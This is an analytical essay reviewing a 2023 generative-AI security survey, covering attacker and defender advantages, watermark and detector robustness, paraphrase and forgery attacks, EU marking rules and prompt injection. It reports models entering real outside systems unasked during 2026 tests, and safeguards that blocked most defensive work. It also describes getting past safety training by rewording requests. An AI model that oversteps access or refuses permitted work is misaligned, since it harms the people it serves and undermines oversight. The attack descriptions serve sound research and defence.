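Dave Chismon of the NCSC gave a more practical reason in September 2026, which Martin reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026). An attacking agent gets a clear signal when a break-in works and loses little when it fails. A defensive agent often can't tell whether it has succeeded. It also works on live systems, where a bad repair can cause the outage it was meant to prevent, so a person has to approve each step. This argument is strong for responding to attacks, but it applies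 less to finding flaws in code before release, where a mistake does much less harm and a test can often show whether a repair works.

In 2026, software makers were issuing repairs at record rates, but in early November officials had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the NCSC reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks. Both reports can be true, since attacks may have risen much less than the number of known flaws. There is no good count of attacks that would have failed without AI, or of attacks that AI-assisted repairs prevented.

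Attackers probably have the advantage for now over organisations that are slow to install security fixes. A newly published fix can help an attacker by revealing where the flaw was. Software makers that can check their code with the best models before release may already be better placed against attackers than they were in 2023.

### Attacks without an attacker

Zhu, Mu and colleagues (2024) divide the subject more usefully than the 2023 survey does in *Generative AI Security*, a survey from the University of California, Berkeley, that is unrelated to CVE-Bench. They treat generative AI as a target, a "fool" and a tool. It is a target when someone attacks the model, for example by prompt injection. It is a fool when people rely on it unwisely and it leaks private data or writes insecure code, without anyone intending harm. It is a tool when a criminal uses it against somebody else.

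All four attacks in the earlier survey belong mainly under "tool". Prompt injection, which Barrett and colleagues mention in passing, is central to "target". They describe the four weaknesses as behaviour that an adversary may use, but "fool" fits some of their examples better, because no adversary tricked the New York lawyer or Snapchat's chatbot.

Barrett and colleagues assume a human attacker almost throughout. Even when they warn of unforeseen dangers, they describe "threats that are only limited by the imagination of an attacker". Co-author Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety spoke at the workshop about catastrophic risks from AI, which include harm that no person intends. The survey covers that subject only briefly, and mentions ChaosGPT only as an example of how easy misuse had become.

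Zhu and colleagues have no category for an agent that causes harm on its own either. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta entered real outside systems during security tests, although nobody had asked them to attack those systems. The Berkeley group knew of no good solution to prompt injection beyond training models on known attacks, so they recommended watching models for unusual behaviour and denying them sensitive actions such as spending money. Those measures would also reduce the damage from an agent that goes wrong without an attacker.

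## Which research problems did the survey set, and what has come of them?

Barrett and colleagues set ten research goals. The one they develop in detail is how to tell AI-made content from human-made. By late 2026 EU law required AI companies to mark their output, and Anthropic was watermarking its models' text, although a determined person can still remove the mark. Progress on the other goals is harder to judge, partly because none came with a measurable target.

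The authors hoped to see results on four goals within one or two years:

1. Find uses for detectors and watermarks in which they help despite their weaknesses.
2. Measure systematically how well LLMs handle code, since the evidence was anecdotal.
3. Train LLMs to write secure code.
4. Build a shared repository of the best current attacks and defenses, with a service that lets other people use the defenses.

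They expected the other six to take longer:

1. Combine technical and social measures, such as online reputation systems and legal liability for developers.
2. Protect models with several layers of defense.
3. Work out whose values a model should follow when people disagree.
4. Make research on large models affordable for universities and small companies.
5. Bring governments, universities and companies together to make policy.
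6. Ground models' statements in authoritative sources.

### Four kinds of detector

Trained detectors are neural networks that learn from labelled examples of human and AI content. Zero-shot detectors use statistical signs and need no such training. DetectGPT, for example, makes small changes to a passage and checks whether a model assigns the new versions a lower probability. AI text tends to be near a peak of probability, so most changes lower it.

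Retrieval-based detectors keep a database of everything a model has written and search it for passages similar in meaning to the text being checked. This means storing users' conversations, which is a serious privacy problem. The fourth kind of detector looks for a watermark that the developer put in the text.

A watermark needs one procedure to embed a signal, usually with a secret key, and another that uses the key to check for it. In a widely studied scheme for text, the key and the previous token divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. The model favours green tokens, and the lists change at every step, so a reader notices nothing. The detector reconstructs the lists and counts the green tokens.

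Suppose half the vocabulary is green each time. A person who doesn't know the lists will use about 150 green tokens in a 300-token text, and the chance of reaching 200 by luck is less than one in 100 million. In a 30-token text, however, about one human writer in 20 would reach the same proportion, 20 green tokens, so short texts are hard to judge even when nobody has tampered with them.

### The removal game

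Barrett and colleagues define a watermark's robustness using a game. A challenger gives an adversary watermarked content, and the adversary returns a modified version. The adversary wins if the detector no longer finds the watermark.

Without another rule, the adversary could always win by submitting something unrelated. Cryptographers usually limit an adversary's computing power, but nobody had found a way to prove a watermark secure under that limit. The survey instead proposes requiring the new version to stay close to the original. Researchers can then plot how often the attack succeeds against how much the adversary has to change, and use the area under that curve to measure robustness.

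"Close" has to mean close in whatever makes the content useful to the adversary. If someone wants to insult a person and can remove the watermark only by removing the insult, the attack has failed. A test can also make a watermark look stronger than it is, because the designer may not think of the best attack.

### What rewording does to a detector

According to the survey, five rounds of rewording by an AI paraphraser cut one watermark detector's success rate from 97% to 15%, at a false positive rate of 1%. The result comes from *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), by Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues, including Soheil Feizi. A later version of that paper gives a larger fall, from 99.3% to 9.7%.

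Suppose a university checks 10,000 essays, of which AI wrote 500, and every student who used AI also used the paraphraser:

| | No rewording | Five rounds of rewording |
|---|---|---|
| AI essays correctly flagged | 485 | 75 |
| Human essays wrongly flagged | 95 | 95 |
| Share of flags that are right | 84% | 44% |

Rewording doesn't reduce the 95 false accusations, so most of the students the detector flags are now innocent. Some groups may also be falsely accused more often than others. Barrett and colleagues cite evidence that some detectors are biased against people who write English as a second language, and an average error rate can hide this bias.

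The paraphrased text was usually still usable. Human raters gave about 70% of the passages a high score for preserving the content and 89% a high score for grammar or quality. Paraphrasing also weakened other detectors. The retrieval-based detector found almost all the passages after one rewording but less than 60% after five. OpenAI's trained detector held up better against a weaker paraphraser, falling from 100% to about 92%, and to 80% when the attacker tried ten versions of each passage and kept the best.

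Sadasivan and colleagues also made detectors flag human writing as AI-generated. If a teacher asked a chatbot to paraphrase a student's own essay, the chatbot's database would then hold a near-copy, and a retrieval-based detector would flag the original. To fool the watermark detector, they queried a model a million times and worked out its green lists for 181 common words, which was enough to help a person write text that the detector classified as the model's.

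This complicates the survey's advice on when to use watermarks. Barrett and colleagues recommend them where nobody has a reason to remove them, partly because forging one "seems hard" if the scheme has a secret key. But they also report that attackers can deduce the hidden signal and add it to human-written text.

### A limit on every detector

Sadasivan and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any detector that judges a text by its wording. It uses two quantities.

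AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen AI-written text higher than a randomly chosen human-written one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much a model's writing differs from people's. For any set of texts, there is some chance that a model's text falls in the set and some chance that a person's does. TV is the largest difference between these two chances across all possible sets. It is 0 if people and models write identically and 1 if their texts never overlap.

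A detector flags some set of texts, so the share of AI texts it catches can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. If TV is 0.1 and the false positive rate is 1%, no detector can catch more than 11% of AI texts. Averaging this ceiling over every possible false positive rate gives the limit:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

- For TV = 0.5, the limit is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.125 = 0.875.
- For TV = 0.1, it is 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.005 = 0.595.

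The mathematics is sound, but it does not establish how large TV is for real models. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that TV shrinks as models get better at imitating people, and they found this pattern in artificial data and in GPT-2 models of increasing size. But training a chatbot to please its users does not necessarily make its prose more like ordinary human writing. Watermarks deliberately raise TV, so the limit matters for them mainly after someone has paraphrased the text.

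*Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (Krishna, Song and colleagues, 2023) argues that the limit does not apply to its retrieval-based detector, because the detector searches a record of past output and does not depend on how the text reads. The proof indeed does not cover this detector, but repeated paraphrasing still defeated it in practice.

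### Why more text helps

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues gave a more general reply in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023). The limit for TV = 0.1 makes detection look hopeless from one short text, but small differences add up over many texts from the same source.

If a phrase appears in 55% of a bot's posts and 45% of a person's, checking one post for it gives an AUROC of only 0.55. Over 100 independent posts, the bot will use it about 55 times and the person about 45 times, give or take five, and the AUROC rises to about 0.92. The number of samples needed grows with 1/TV², where TV is the total variation distance between human and AI writing, so halving that distance quadruples the number of samples needed.

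Chakraborty and colleagues found the same effect in real text. A simple detector's AUROC rose from 73% to 97% with two passages from the same source instead of one. Paraphrasing lowered another detector's performance by about 15%, but longer passages still improved detection.

This helps a social media company that can examine thousands of posts from a suspicious account. It helps much less when a teacher has one essay or someone is deciding whether to trust a single email. The survey's discussion of the limit omits this reply, although the reply appeared two months before the workshop.

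### Watermarks in everyday use

Companies that offer generative AI in the EU must now mark their output in a machine-readable form. The duty applied to new systems from 2 August 2026 and to older ones from 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Jarovsky (2026) notes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

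The practical steps are in a voluntary code, announced in the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). GeekWire reports that about 190 organisations signed the code, but only 82 signed the section on marking. Those 82 include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral.

Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains one deployed system, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. When several next words would do equally well, an LLM normally picks one using a random number. Anthropic instead derives that number from a secret key and the preceding few words, so anyone with the key can later check whether the word choices match those numbers. Code, plain facts and human text that the model has only proofread leave little room for a signal, because the model makes few free choices there.

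By December the watermark covered Anthropic's current models and many older ones, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. On six older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control randomness. The detector is open only to approved organisations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and educational bodies, though the company plans to widen access. Restricting access has a security benefit. Barrett and colleagues found that existing watermarks withstood attack only when the attacker could not use the detection algorithm.

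Anthropic acknowledges that heavy editing, paraphrasing or translation can remove the watermark, so text without it wasn't necessarily written by a person. It also acknowledges that a watermark doesn't prove that the model came up with the ideas. For example, if a student writes an essay in Polish and has Claude translate it into English, the translation will carry the watermark.

Other companies are further along with images than with text. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* describes attaching signed information about a file's origin and adding Google's SynthID watermark, which can survive when that information is lost. The company was extending this to audio and still working on text. Massin (2026) writes in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* that Google has also been working with Apple, NVIDIA and other companies on marking.

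Critics complained that watermarks would make AI writing worse. Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the code, replied that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the drafters had agreed with the major providers on a threshold of 200 tokens, or about 150 words. *The Watermarking Era* (Uuk, 2026) summarises the dispute. The example scam email in Kang's 2023 paper would barely meet the threshold. A criminal can also use an open model with no watermark.

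The duty therefore helps most with people who have no reason to hide their use of AI, which is close to what Barrett and colleagues expected. The deadline for older systems passed only days ago, so it is too early to know how many companies have complied.

### Secure code, grounding and layers of defense

LLMs learn to write insecure code from code that programmers post online. Barrett and colleagues wanted developers to train the models on examples of secure code and to use feedback from compilers, the programs that turn source code into a form a computer can run. This feedback only partly solves the problem, because a compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, but code that compiles can still let an attacker in. The most visible progress since then has been in repairing existing code, as in DARPA's contest. That progress doesn't show how often models now write secure code.

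In the survey, a statement is grounded if an ordinary reader would agree that it follows from the chosen source. A second model can check this automatically, or a developer can put relevant passages into the prompt and tell the model to use nothing else. Neither method guarantees a fair answer, since a summary of a drug's side effects may be faithful to one article and ignore the rest. By 2024 companies were connecting LLMs to their own documents in this way, and Christodorescu and colleagues warned in their policy paper that this gave attackers a new route to confidential data. Although grounding can reduce one of the survey's dangers, it can increase another, prompt injection, because the model has to read whatever the search returns and attackers can hide instructions there.

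The proposed layers of defense are training on human preferences, filters on a model's inputs and outputs, and red teaming, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses. The 2024 policy paper was pessimistic about the first two. Researchers had got past safety training by rewording harmful requests, customising a model could weaken that training, and filtering had theoretical limits. It also called for standard tests and qualified testers, because a company's statement that it has red-teamed a model reveals little about how thorough the testing was. By 2026 some safeguards were strict, but those on the standard GPT-5.6 also blocked most defensive work. Several companies' models still broke into real systems during tests that summer.

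### The shared repository

DARPA has built parts of the repository for fake images, audio and video. Its Semantic Forensics programme, which Barrett and colleagues name as a model, worked with NVIDIA before the company released its image generator StyleGAN3. The researchers' detectors, which had not been trained on StyleGAN3 images, recognised them with an AUROC above 0.99. NVIDIA held back the generator until the detectors were ready, and both came out on the same day. DARPA later announced a series of open challenges for detecting AI-made media.

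This is the kind of cooperation the survey recommended, but it covers only part of the subject. The survey proposed a place where anyone designing a defense could find the strongest known attack on it, covering watermarks as well as deepfakes. It is unclear whether anyone has built one.

### Influence

The organisers took up some of the goals themselves. Their second workshop, in Reston, Virginia, on 16 October 2023, dealt with policy, the limits of aligning models with human intentions and the limits of detection, according to their announcement. The May 2024 policy paper by Christodorescu and colleagues cites the survey as the published record of the first workshop. The policy paper adds newer attacks on watermarks and distinguishes schemes that keep the detection key secret from those that let anyone check for a watermark.

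The survey's list of dangers reappeared that summer at a Computing Research Association conference. Christodorescu and colleagues' account of the panel includes most of the survey's attacks and weaknesses, some in the same words. But two of the workshop's organisers ran the discussion and John Mitchell, another co-author, was on the panel, so the same group was repeating its views. Mitchell added that he thought researchers could solve prompt injection with methods like those used in network security, though it might take time.

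Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, had counted 40 citations of the survey by May 2026. The true number is probably higher, because Crossref counts only references that publishers send it. Authors often cite a paper as background, so the count does not show whether the survey changed what anyone worked on.

The watermarks now in use have a different origin. Anthropic traces its method to computer scientist Scott Aaronson's 2022 proposal and to Google DeepMind's work, and says it adopted watermarking to comply with EU law. Kang's CVE-Bench provides some of the systematic measurement set out in the second short-term goal, but he was already studying LLM misuse before the workshop. The survey's references show that researchers were also working on most of the other goals by then, so later progress on them is weak evidence of the survey's influence.
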